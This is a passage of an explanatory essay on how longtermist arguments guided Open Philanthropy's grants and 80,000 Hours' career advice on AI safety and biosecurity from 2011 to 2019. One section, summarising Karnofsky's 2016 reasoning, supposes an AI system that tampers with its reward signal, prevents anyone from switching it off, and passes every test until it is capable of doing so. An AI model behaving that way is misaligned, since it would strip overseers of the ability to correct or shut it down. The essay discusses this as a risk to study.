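# How longtermist ideas shaped philanthropy and career advice in AI safety and biosecurity

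## The longtermist argument and what a donor needs besides it

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism roughly as the moral position that positively influencing the long-term future, over thousands or even millions of years, is a key priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that our effect on the far future is the most important feature of what we do today. Since about 2011, a small group of donors and career advisers has used these ideas, often in a weakened form, to decide which problems to fund and which jobs to recommend. They have focused mostly on AI safety and biosecurity. AI safety is research and policy work meant to stop advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Biosecurity is the work of preventing dangerous disease outbreaks, natural or man-made, and preparing for those that still occur.

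Most of these donors and advisers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members disagree about what those are. Some give to malaria prevention, some campaign against factory farming, and some try to lower the chance of human extinction. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, researches charities and publishes estimates of how much good they do per dollar. The charities it recommends work mostly on health in poor countries. 80,000 Hours, a charity that started in Oxford in 2011, gives free career advice to people who want to do good through their work. It is named after the number of hours in a career, which is roughly 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

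### Three premises

Bostrom (2003) made an early version of the argument in *Astronomical Waste*. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and a civilisation that had settled our supercluster of galaxies could use it to support vast numbers of people. On his most conservative count, which assumes they would all be biological humans, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Even so, Bostrom concluded that whether settlement happens matters far more than how soon, because galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do now could bring settlement forward by more than years or decades. He estimated that cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

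Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He concluded that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should put reducing existential risk first.

Nobody has to share Bostrom's interest in superclusters to accept the skeleton of this. It has three premises:

1. People who will live in the future count morally, and they count no less for living later.
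2. There may be a very great number of them.
3. Some things that people can do now would predictably change their prospects.

If all three hold, improving those prospects is among the most valuable things anyone can do.

Moral philosophers mostly accept the first premise. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) borrows a case from Derek Parfit in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years from now. Discounting welfare by 5 percent a year would make the earlier injury over a hundred times worse than the later one, which is very hard to believe. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) concede in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that even a modest discount for time as such would defeat the longtermist argument. They cite a survey in which only 38 percent of economists who work on discounting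 favoured a rate of zero.

A harder dispute about the same premise is whether it is good for more people to exist. One can deny this and still count future people equally once they exist. On such a "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but those who are never born lose nothing. Bostrom calculated that, on this view, if nobody now alive could expect to share in the settlement of space, about 40 years of life would be at stake for each of the six billion people of his day. He put that in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, very important without dominating everything else. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some catastrophes would leave a large population alive but with much worse lives, which would be bad on most theories. Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, reaches a similar result for two rivals to total utilitarianism, though the priorities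 shift. Someone who sees no reason to create happy people, but strong reason not to create miserable ones, will care less about preventing extinction and more about preventing future suffering.

The second premise is an estimate of how many people will live in the future. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, future lives (ten billion a century for 10,000 centuries). Space settlement or conscious digital minds would make the number far larger. The argument relies on expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Large scenarios dominate this sum even when they are unlikely. For example, a 0.01 percent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill take 10²⁴ as their main estimate. They have some sympathy with readers who don't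 want the whole case to depend on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios, so they also calculate with 10¹⁸ and with the Earthbound 10¹⁴.

Most actions don't satisfy the third premise, because their predictable effects fade. Greaves and MacAskill look for exceptions in "persistent states", conditions that would last for an extremely long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. Another would be permanent control of the world by a superintelligent AI, or by a dictator who uses one to entrench his rule. An action that changes the odds of entering such a state has effects that do not fade. Their best-supported example is NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which by 2012 had spent a total of $71 million to track over 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across.

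### The sum

The premises combine into a short formula:

*value of a project = change in the probability of catastrophe × value of the future lost*

The change in probability is the difference between how likely the catastrophe is with the project and how likely it is without it. If another donor would have paid for the same work, the difference is zero, even if the work is good. The value lost is the value the future would have had without the catastrophe, minus the value it would still have afterward. After extinction, that remaining value is zero, at least if no other intelligent species takes our place. In Beckstead's version of the rule, an existential risk of x percent reduces the expected value of the future by x percent.

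In his own illustration, he allows a 1 percent chance that humanity's descendants survive for a billion years and, if they do, a further 1 percent chance that they last for 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least ten billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years, a hundred times the gain from making the present century go twice as well.

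The formula is about existential catastrophe, and most disasters fall short of that. A global catastrophic risk is one that could set back civilisation worldwide, whether or not it could cause extinction. A global catastrophic biological risk is one that comes from a natural, accidental or deliberate biological event. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but an existential one only if the survivors never recovered. Parfit, whom Beckstead quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends all later history. A donor who agrees with him will focus on the rare epidemics that nobody might survive rather than on ordinary ones, and may fund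 quite different work as a result.

Greaves and MacAskill apply the formula to spending. Their benchmark is the insecticide-treated bednet, which by GiveWell's figures saved a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For pandemics, they start from a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction this century and suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that chance by a hundredth. For AI, they assume a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would also cut that chance by a hundredth. The table gives their results in equivalent lives saved per $100.

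| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the right-hand column, which assumes a future confined to Earth, asteroid detection does far worse than bednets and pandemic spending does slightly worse. AI safety still does much better than bednets, but its estimate has the least support.

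### What the sum leaves open

Someone with money to give or a career to choose could accept the whole longtermist argument and still not know which project to support or work on. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) make a version of this point in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. On their reading, the standard argument supports moving significantly more resources towards reducing existential risks from technology, but it is consistent with there being no case for adding more once, say, 2 percent of world output goes there.

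The sizes of the risks are in dispute. The pandemic figure above comes from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the chance of an extinction-level pandemic within a century. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, a factor of 12,000. For AI, the only estimates come from surveys of opinion. Beckstead wrote that his thesis did not try to settle which existential risks are largest.

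Money also has to lower the risk by a worthwhile amount. Greaves and MacAskill write that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates for AI safety, so the 1 percent in their calculation is a judgment. Even where the evidence is good, past results are a poor guide to what the next dollar will achieve. On their main estimate, Spaceguard achieved the equivalent of 500 million lives per $100, while finding the remaining large asteroids would achieve 300,000 for the same amount. Beckstead also doubted that the best projects had to target particular risks. Better schooling or political institutions might improve the far future in ways nobody can trace in advance, and a donor who believed that would make very different grants. Greaves and MacAskill also suggest that the best use of money may be to fund research into what works, or to invest it until a better opportunity turns up.

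Feedback is a worse problem, I think fair to say, than either of these for anyone who has to run a grants programme.

A bednet charity can count nets, infections and deaths. If a project lowers the chance of extinction from 5 percent to 4.9 percent, a funder can't observe the difference, because the world looks the same as it would if the project had achieved nothing. Asteroid surveys are unusual because funders can measure progress by how complete the catalogue is. In other areas, funders have to rely on intermediate signs, such as papers, trained researchers or new laws, and trust that these are relevant to the risk.

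Beckstead called his own support for the thesis highly speculative and did not claim great confidence in it. Greaves and MacAskill name three weak points in the argument: the cost-effectiveness numbers, our ignorance of long-run effects, and fanaticism, which is the readiness to give up a sure good for a minute chance of an enormous one. They describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. Many people would save the thousand, even though the gamble has a thousand times the expected value.

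They reply that the real probabilities are not so small. A one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe for $1 billion is well above the one-in-a-million risks for which people put on seat belts. This reply works better for societies than for individuals, since a $10,000 gift with a proportional effect would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting catastrophe. They tentatively lean towards distrusting intuition about numbers that small. Karnofsky, who would come to direct far more money than most philosophers do, had his own doubts about basing grants on "Astronomical Waste".

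### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists filled much of this gap with three criteria for comparing problems. Importance, or scale, is the size of the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and labour already go to it; some writers speak of crowdedness, its opposite. Tractability is how far more effort would help. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

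*good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)*

The terms stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the units in the middle cancel. The framework appeals to donors mostly because they can research each term separately. Suppose one field spends $10 million a year and another spends $10 billion. A gift of $1 million enlarges the small field by 10 percent and the large one by 0.01 percent. If the large field's problem is ten times as important and the two are equally tractable, the gift still does a hundred times as much good in the small field.

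Neglectedness matters because funding has diminishing returns. Sensible funders take the best opportunities first, so later money goes to worse ones. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their case, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects. But neglectedness can mislead funders. A field may be empty because nothing in it works, or because the first few grants achieve little until there are enough researchers to learn from one another.

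Longtermism enters this calculation only through importance, so people who reject it can use the same tool and sometimes arrive at the same problems. If we apply the AI figures above to only eight billion deaths and place no value on later generations, $1 billion averts an expected 80,000 deaths, or 0.008 per $100, about a third of the bednet rate. If we then change only the forecast, raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, the bottom of the range that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to expert judgment, the result is 0.08 per $100, roughly three times the bednet rate.

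Tractability, the share of a problem that 1 percent more effort would solve, takes the most guesswork. For a problem with no track record, estimating that share is close to answering the donor's original question, and researchers who later published cost-effectiveness estimates had to guess at it too. The criteria also rank problems rather than the projects donors fund or the jobs people take. Someone who has settled on pandemics still has to choose between a vaccine laboratory and a policy institute, and a graduate has to ask whether she would be good at working in either.

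## 2011–2016: How Open Philanthropy chose pandemics and AI

Open Philanthropy, which became a leading funder of both AI safety and biosecurity, started as a side project at GiveWell. Until 2011, GiveWell picked its areas in advance and ruled out charities outside them. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) said that GiveWell's staff would spend about a quarter of their research time on a new arm that could consider any cause and any kind of project. Donors had promised the new arm at least $1 million before they knew what the money would pay for.

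Much more would come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They met GiveWell in early 2011, and the rigour of its research impressed them immediately, Tuna recalls in *Teaming Up With GiveWell*, published by their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation joined GiveWell's search for causes. Karnofsky (2013) reported in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)* that the two organisations were ready to move from short surveys of causes to "deep dives". In August 2014 GiveWell renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project.

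### The 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky had been hearing about AI risk since 2007 from supporters of the Singularity Institute, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Its best-known thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, believed that a sufficiently powerful AI would be catastrophic unless its goals matched human values. GiveWell (2010) called the risks and upsides of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject, but did not consider the Institute a good place to donate.

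GiveWell Labs removed the rule that had kept charities like the Singularity Institute out of consideration, and readers kept asking about the institute. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell still would not recommend it.

Karnofsky summarised the Institute's case roughly as follows. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an AI far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. It will pursue whatever goal its designers gave it, and nobody will be able to stop it. Almost any goal would lead it to wipe out humanity, because the things people value are a tiny subset of what is possible. So researchers must work out beforehand how to specify a safe goal.

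Karnofsky thought that anyone who followed this plan would probably cause the disaster. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent if the Institute switched on its system, even after 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its formal argument that the design was safe. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

Karnofsky also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best option and leaves the decision to a person, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. An agent would also carry out the option it chose. He expected that very advanced AI could run as a tool too, and that people could use it to help solve the safety problem, which might make the Institute's theoretical work redundant.

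This depends on people being content to leave AI as a tool. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a systems administrator described how automation usually proceeds. People write a program that answers a question and, once its answers are reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky had considered a more extreme version, in which rival teams rush to build agents to gain power. He argued that people that reckless would also ignore any safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

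The rest of Karnofsky's case concerned the organisation, which he thought had few endorsements or achievements. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, largely agreed with his criticism of its past competence. Karnofsky also rejected the argument that the stakes are so high that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. Yet he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy and planned to look into it further.

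### The ranking of June 2014

Two years later, GiveWell Labs had surveyed seven global catastrophic risks, from asteroids to antibiotic resistance. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger, a GiveWell researcher who later led Open Philanthropy, ranked the ones it might work on by importance, crowdedness and tractability. He thought these risks were important and uncrowded. Governments and insurers pay little attention to very unlikely disasters, and future generations, who would gain much of the benefit from prevention, cannot hold today's institutions to account. He expected tractability to be poor because humanity has little practice with such disasters and donors get little feedback.

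Berger tentatively concluded that natural risks were smaller than man-made ones. *Homo sapiens* is several hundred thousand years old. Suppose that the species had always faced a 10 percent chance of dying out in every 10,000 years. In 300,000 years it would have gone through 30 such periods, so its chance of surviving them all would be:

*0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4 percent*

Humanity has survived, so the true rate is probably lower than 10 percent per 10,000 years. At 1 percent, humanity would have had a 74 percent chance of surviving this long, so its survival is hardly evidence against a rate that low. Even the 10 percent rate is only about 0.1 percent a century.

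Berger acknowledged a well-known weakness in the argument. Only members of a surviving species can do the calculation, so they would find an unbroken record of survival whatever the odds had been. He therefore checked the result against figures for particular hazards. The US National Research Council estimated the yearly chance of an asteroid impact that might cause a global catastrophe at 1 in 700,000. NASA had already tracked 93 percent of the asteroids large enough to cause one, and none was on course to hit Earth in the next few centuries. The remaining chance of such an impact was about 1 in 100,000 over the next hundred years.

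No such record exists for nuclear weapons or biotechnology, which are only decades old. Berger guessed that each of his three leading candidates might have at least a 1 percent chance of causing extreme harm within 50 to 100 years, though he called these risks very difficult to quantify. The table gives his reasoning for these three and for three risks he ranked lower.

| Risk | Chance of extreme harm | Money already going to it | Berger's judgment |
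|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics and biological weapons | Perhaps 1% or more in 50–100 years | About $5 billion from the US government in 2012; one US foundation at a low level | First choice |
| Climate disaster, or conflict over geoengineering | Perhaps 1% or more in 50–100 years | About $10 million a year worldwide for geoengineering research | Second choice |
| Advanced AI | Perhaps 1% or more in 50–100 years, pending further study | Very little from philanthropy | Third, disputed |
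| Nuclear weapons | No figure | Tens of millions a year from philanthropy | As dangerous, but more crowded |
| Large volcanic eruptions | Under 1% in a century | Very little from philanthropy | Nobody can prevent them |
| Asteroids | About 1 in 100,000 in a century | NASA's tracking programme | Small and well covered |

Apart from climate and nuclear security, Berger knew of no risk on which philanthropists spent more than single-digit millions of dollars. Climate change as a whole received hundreds of millions a year from US philanthropy, so instead of joining the campaign to cut emissions, he proposed to study solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It might be cheap enough for one small country to try alone, and he wanted better research and rules before anyone did, but he was not proposing that anyone use it.

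How much a gift adds to biosecurity funding depends on whether one counts government money. A gift of $1 million would enlarge a $5 million philanthropic field by 20 percent but add only 0.02 percent to the US government's $5 billion. Berger argued that the distinction between philanthropic and government money might matter, because foundations have different incentives from governments and might influence how governments spend their much larger budgets. That is plausible, but it makes the case for biosecurity depend on grantees who can change policy. Berger admitted that he did not yet know what a donor should fund.

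The staff disagreed about AI. Most academic AI researchers did not see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and Berger was inclined to defer to them. But it interested him that he could find no rigorous public assessment behind their lack of concern, and he thought one might be worth funding even if it showed that they were right. In a note added to Berger's post, Karnofsky rated the cause considerably higher. He thought the stakes justified work even if it had a fairly low probability of having any effect, and he suspected that researchers had neglected the problem without good reason.

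### How longtermist was the choice?

A few weeks later, in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) broadly accepted that most of the good his organisation did might go to future generations. Without that belief, he wrote, he would probably favour helping the poor in developing countries and take far more interest in animal welfare, so longtermism did help to put these risks on the list.

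He did not accept the stronger conclusion that Bostrom drew in "Astronomical Waste". He saw no obvious flaw in the reasoning and gave it some weight. But it relied on largely speculative predictions about the distant future, and he did not think it rational to let such an argument dominate his decisions.

Karnofsky also thought that a donor who accepted the whole argument would not have to work on catastrophes and might still reasonably buy bednets. He argued that people who took solid opportunities to do some good had a better record of improving the far future than people who acted on theories about it. His examples ranged from the steam engine to small contributions to economic growth. He added that tangible work teaches people more, and that a richer, more capable society may cope better with disasters. He called reducing catastrophic risk promising, but thought nobody yet had grounds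 for calling it clearly the most important cause.

Much of Karnofsky's argument rests on examples from economic history that favour his side. Inventors and traders far outnumbered people who planned for the distant future, so one would expect them to account for more of the progress even if planning worked better per person. The case for bednets is still a sensible response to uncertainty, but it is a weaker guide for a foundation with time to study the alternatives. Karnofsky himself said that better-informed donors should take more speculative chances.

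He also cared less than most longtermists about the line between extinction and lesser disasters. In a conversation recorded that January (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), Karnofsky pointed out that rapid growth in living standards had lasted only since the Industrial Revolution and that nobody fully understood why it began, so a disaster that killed far fewer than everyone might end it for good. Yudkowsky replied that a 90 percent chance of ending humanity's prospects is 90 times as large as a 1 percent chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but doubted that anyone could estimate such chances well enough to use it.

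His position makes it easier to justify the 2014 ranking without counting unborn people. A 1 percent chance this century of a pandemic that kills a tenth of seven billion people would mean seven million expected deaths, or 70,000 a year. Berger put expected deaths from natural catastrophes at perhaps hundreds or thousands a year. Someone who cared only about people alive today could rank pandemics well above asteroids, but whether they would also rank them above malaria would depend on how much a grant could reduce the risk. Global catastrophic risks were on the list because of concern for future generations, and were ranked by estimates of danger and funding.

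### What moved AI up

In early 2015 Open Philanthropy published a new ranking, again with biosecurity first. Its staff thought that only AI might pose a greater threat of massive disruption to civilisation. They expected better preparation to help against natural pandemics soon and engineered ones later. They also thought the field was complicated enough to need a full-time specialist, and they made hiring one a top priority. AI was in the second group, alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Few people worked on AI risk, and the staff did not know what would be left to fund after Elon Musk promised $10 million for research.

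Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation of AI when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, was planning a conference on the subject. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended on Open Philanthropy's behalf. Afterward, prominent AI researchers and others called in an open letter for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Open Philanthropy considered the conference and its aftermath a major reason to change its mind, and later helped fund the Institute's research grants.

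The letter was weak evidence about catastrophe. GiveWell's staff admitted in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) that they did not know how many signatories thought losing control of AI was a problem worth researching. By their reasoning, the answer could not have lowered AI's priority. If many signatories thought so, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If people had signed without considering it, experts were neglecting the question, which was also a reason for concern.

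Karnofsky learned more from the lack of counterarguments, as he explained in September 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that every important subject has experts, and that if the relevant experts ignored the Singularity Institute, they probably had good reasons. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have any concrete objection.

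Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky thought its message was much like the Institute's, only clearer, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. But Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use the distinction he had drawn between tools and agents. He had also come to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, might make agents easier to build than tools.

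He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The people who had thought hardest about the risk were Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, the charity he had turned down. He had earlier found effective altruists' arguments thin and their organisations unimpressive, but he now saw their interest in AI as a real early insight and regarded them as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. He also became willing to fund the growth of their community.

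This reasoning was somewhat circular. Karnofsky trusted effective altruists more partly because they had worried about AI early, and he took their arguments about AI more seriously partly because he trusted them more. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether they were right about AI. He also considered whether his social life had influenced him, since Beckstead was both his colleague and his housemate, but thought this was a relatively minor factor. He also had evidence that did not depend on his friends, most importantly how mainstream researchers responded to *Superintelligence*.

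The third change was in Karnofsky's view of feedback. In 2007 he had thought that people almost never achieve much without trying something, seeing the result and adjusting. Studying the history of philanthropy and science weakened that belief. Foundations had succeeded with projects that offered little feedback, and laboratories such as Bell Labs had produced great value by aiming at distant goals with little competition. He was also struck by how many of Jeremy Bentham's moral conclusions, which repelled people at the time, look right today.

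One objection to these examples is that people remember the successes. Karnofsky doubted that this explained everything, because a few of the largest foundations had several successes each. He still valued feedback and defended donors who preferred GiveWell's charities. None of the three changes he described was a new view of how much future people matter.

### The case for AI in 2016

By then AI had become a major priority. In May, Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave three more specific tests, any one of which would probably be enough:

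- AI could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or most of the world's wages in 2016.
- An AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, became the main driver of such a transition.

He put the chance of this within 20 years at at least 10 percent. He was only moderately confident in that figure, but highly confident that a thorough investigation would support at least 1 percent.

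Karnofsky found surveys of limited help. In the one he considered most useful, leading AI researchers gave the year by which they thought there was a 10 percent chance that machines could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He suspected that most of the researchers had answered off the cuff.

He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three others listed the main kinds of reasoning that AI still could not reproduce. The list did not seem especially long, and many of the problems looked like they might have overlapping solutions. Recent progress also suggested that one method could work in many areas. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, had cut the best system's error rate in an image-recognition contest from 28.2 percent in 2010 to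 3.6 percent in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1 percent. It had also improved speech recognition and helped a computer beat a top professional at the board game Go.

All three advisers were close friends of Karnofsky's, and outsiders could not check the discussions. The estimate was therefore an informed opinion, as he said himself, and readers had little reason to share his confidence in it. But it differed from the argument he had rejected in 2012, in which a donor has no real evidence for a probability and gives anyway because the possible benefit is so large. Karnofsky had looked for evidence that could have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems. He also gave some other advances, including meat grown from stem cells that could compete with ordinary meat, a chance of 5 percent or less over the same 20 years.

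In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky then applied the usual three criteria. He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but he worried that people might misuse a very powerful technology and that accidents might happen when a system pursued a badly specified goal. For example, a system that learns by seeking reward might discover that it could tamper with its reward signal and prevent anyone from switching it off. It could pass every test before it became capable enough to do this. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes were higher than those of any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had explored, even if there was only a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would come in time to matter.

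He saw the field as neglected because few people did technical safety work and no other private funder gave on Musk's scale. His main doubt had long been tractability, since transformative AI might be more than 100 years away. But he had come to think that researchers could already work on useful technical problems, and that a foundation could help a new field grow even if the first projects failed. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had held back partly because of the shortage of people, but a year later it saw that shortage as a reason to fund recruiting and training.

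Open Philanthropy was mainly betting senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Karnofsky knew of few projects ready for a grant and was unsure whether he would find large ones that year. He was following what Open Philanthropy called hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few great successes.

He had many reservations, including that publicity might provoke bad regulation, that AI companies might solve the problems anyway, and that his advisers and the effective altruism community might form an "echo chamber". To test his views, the staff approached 35 AI researchers outside their circle and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but a few prominent researchers whom they thought likely to be sceptical had declined to talk, which makes the result less reassuring.

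The 20-year forecast also made the case less dependent on longtermism, because most people alive in 2016 could expect to live until 2036 and be affected by the technology themselves. Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have remained a focus area without the forecast, but at a lower priority.

### The forecast ten years on

The 20 years end in May 2036. By late 2026, a little over halfway through, AI had not clearly met any of Karnofsky's three tests. Human scientists still directed most research, and much of the world's paid work was physical.

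Karnofsky's account of how progress might happen has held up well. Many people he spoke to had assumed that each intellectual skill would need its own breakthrough. Instead, developers have used deep learning to build general systems that write software, translate and solve difficult mathematical problems. Karnofsky named unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, as a problem that might slow the field dramatically. Today's language models acquire most of their abilities in much this way.

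None of this can settle whether 10 percent was the right number. A forecast of at least 10 percent could still have been reasonable if transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, and may have been far too low if it has. Karnofsky once gave significant weight to the objection that any safety work done in the 2010s would concern methods nobody used by the time it mattered. The record is more relevant to that objection, because deep learning and reinforcement learning, the methods that worried him in 2016, are still central to the field.

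## 2011–2019: How 80,000 Hours came to recommend careers in AI safety and biosecurity

By 2016, Open Philanthropy was willing to fund more AI safety work than the field could do, because so few people worked on the problem. 80,000 Hours set out to find more people to work on it, although it had begun by advising many of its readers to earn money and give it away.

In February 2011 Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill, later a co-author of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, gave a lecture on how to do good with a career. According to 80,000 Hours, they were surprised when several people in the audience completely changed their career plans and several asked them to start an organisation. They started one part-time that year. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, it was called High Impact Careers for about a year and at first strongly emphasised earning to give, which means taking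 a well-paid job to donate a large share of the income.

The case for earning to give depends on replaceability, the subject of the MacAskill paper that inspired 80,000 Hours' name. Suppose a charity has two good applicants for one job. Whoever takes it adds only the difference between her work and what the other applicant would have done. If one of them goes into banking instead and gives the charity $100,000 a year, it gets money it would not otherwise have had, since the banker she displaced would probably have kept it. But the donation only helps if the charity can turn it into results, which it can't do without good people to hire.

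### The talent gap

80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) argued for direct work, meaning work on a problem itself. One of its examples was AI safety, where donors were ready to give more but saw too few people who could use the money. From about then, 80,000 Hours steered readers away from earning to give and towards research, advocacy and policy.

Two years later Daniel Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, described the same shortage from the funder's side in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He said Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build a field of AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should handle very powerful AI. No academic discipline already had people who understood geopolitics, machine learning and the history of technology. He was more confident about technical safety research, because computer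 science departments were full of people with the right skills, and he wanted to reach them while they were still PhD students.

Dewey's account supports the claim, but he and 80,000 Hours were hardly independent of each other. He was one of the experts it consulted for its 2017 profile of AI risk. Open Philanthropy also helped fund 80,000 Hours. A copy of its grant page in Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours — General Support (2018)* shows a recommended grant of $510,000 in 2018 and lists Nick Beckstead as one of the two investigators.

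The other evidence came from surveys of leaders of effective altruist organisations, run in 2017, 2018 and 2019 by 80,000 Hours and its parent charity at the time, the Centre for Effective Altruism. On average, the leaders felt shorter of talent than of money. In 2019 they rated the talent shortage 3 out of 5 and the funding shortage 1 out of 5. In the first two surveys they also put a money value on keeping a recent hire, and some readers found the sums hard to believe. *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* similarly reports that donors and researchers typically thought it worth over $1 million in extra donations to get someone into a senior position one to three years sooner.

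In 2018, 80,000 Hours published a post on what these valuations meant, "if anything", and why organisations didn't hire faster if new employees were worth so much. There are good reasons to discount the valuations. An organisation with plenty of money will put a high dollar value on a colleague partly because an extra dollar does little for it. The leaders were also valuing people they had already selected and trained, which is a poor guide to what the next applicant would add. And hiring takes up the time of senior staff, who may be the scarcest resource.

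The leaders could speak only for their own organisations. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the balance between the need for people and the need for money differed from cause to cause, and that someone who thought poverty was the most important problem still had good reason to earn to give. A commenter added that organisations calling themselves effective altruist accounted for a small part of the work worth doing.

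In November 2018, 80,000 Hours largely conceded the point, writing that the confusion was "partly our fault" and that problems lacked people with specific skills. It accepted that the surveys had misled many readers, and in April 2019 it put a warning at the top of the original article. Its remaining claim, that AI safety needed more people who could lead research, was narrower and more believable. It did not mean that everyone who wanted to help could get a job.

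### Scoring the world's problems

To decide which problems most needed people, 80,000 Hours scored them on the three criteria that Open Philanthropy also used. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes the method. The scales are logarithmic, with every two points representing a factor of ten, so readers can add the three scores instead of multiplying the underlying quantities.

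- **Scale** runs from 0 to 16. A problem scores 16 if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, 14 if it would cut it by one point, and so on down. Other columns give equivalents in income or in years of healthy life.
- **Neglectedness** runs from 0 to 12. A problem on which the world spends $100,000 a year or less scores 12, one that gets $10 million scores 8, and one that gets $100 billion scores 0.
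- **Solvability** runs from 0 to 8. If doubling the effort would solve the whole problem, the score is 8; if it would solve 1 percent, the score is 4. 80,000 Hours introduced this definition in February 2017, in place of a looser qualitative one.

Robert Wiblin, then director of research, applied the method to AI in a 2017 profile. He estimated a 1 to 10 percent chance that machine intelligence would cause a serious catastrophe within 100 years. The ends of that range score 14 and 16 for scale, so he gave AI 15, which corresponds to a risk of about 3 percent. He gave it 8 for neglectedness, based on spending of about $10 million a year. He thought doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1 percent, so he gave it 4 for solvability, bringing the total to 27.

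We can turn that total back into an effect. In the rubric, $10 million a year is equivalent to about 100 full-time staff, so one more person adds 1 percent to the effort. If 100 percent more effort removes 1 percent of the risk, 1 percent more removes about 0.01 percent of it:

*3% × 0.01% = 0.0003%, or about three in a million*

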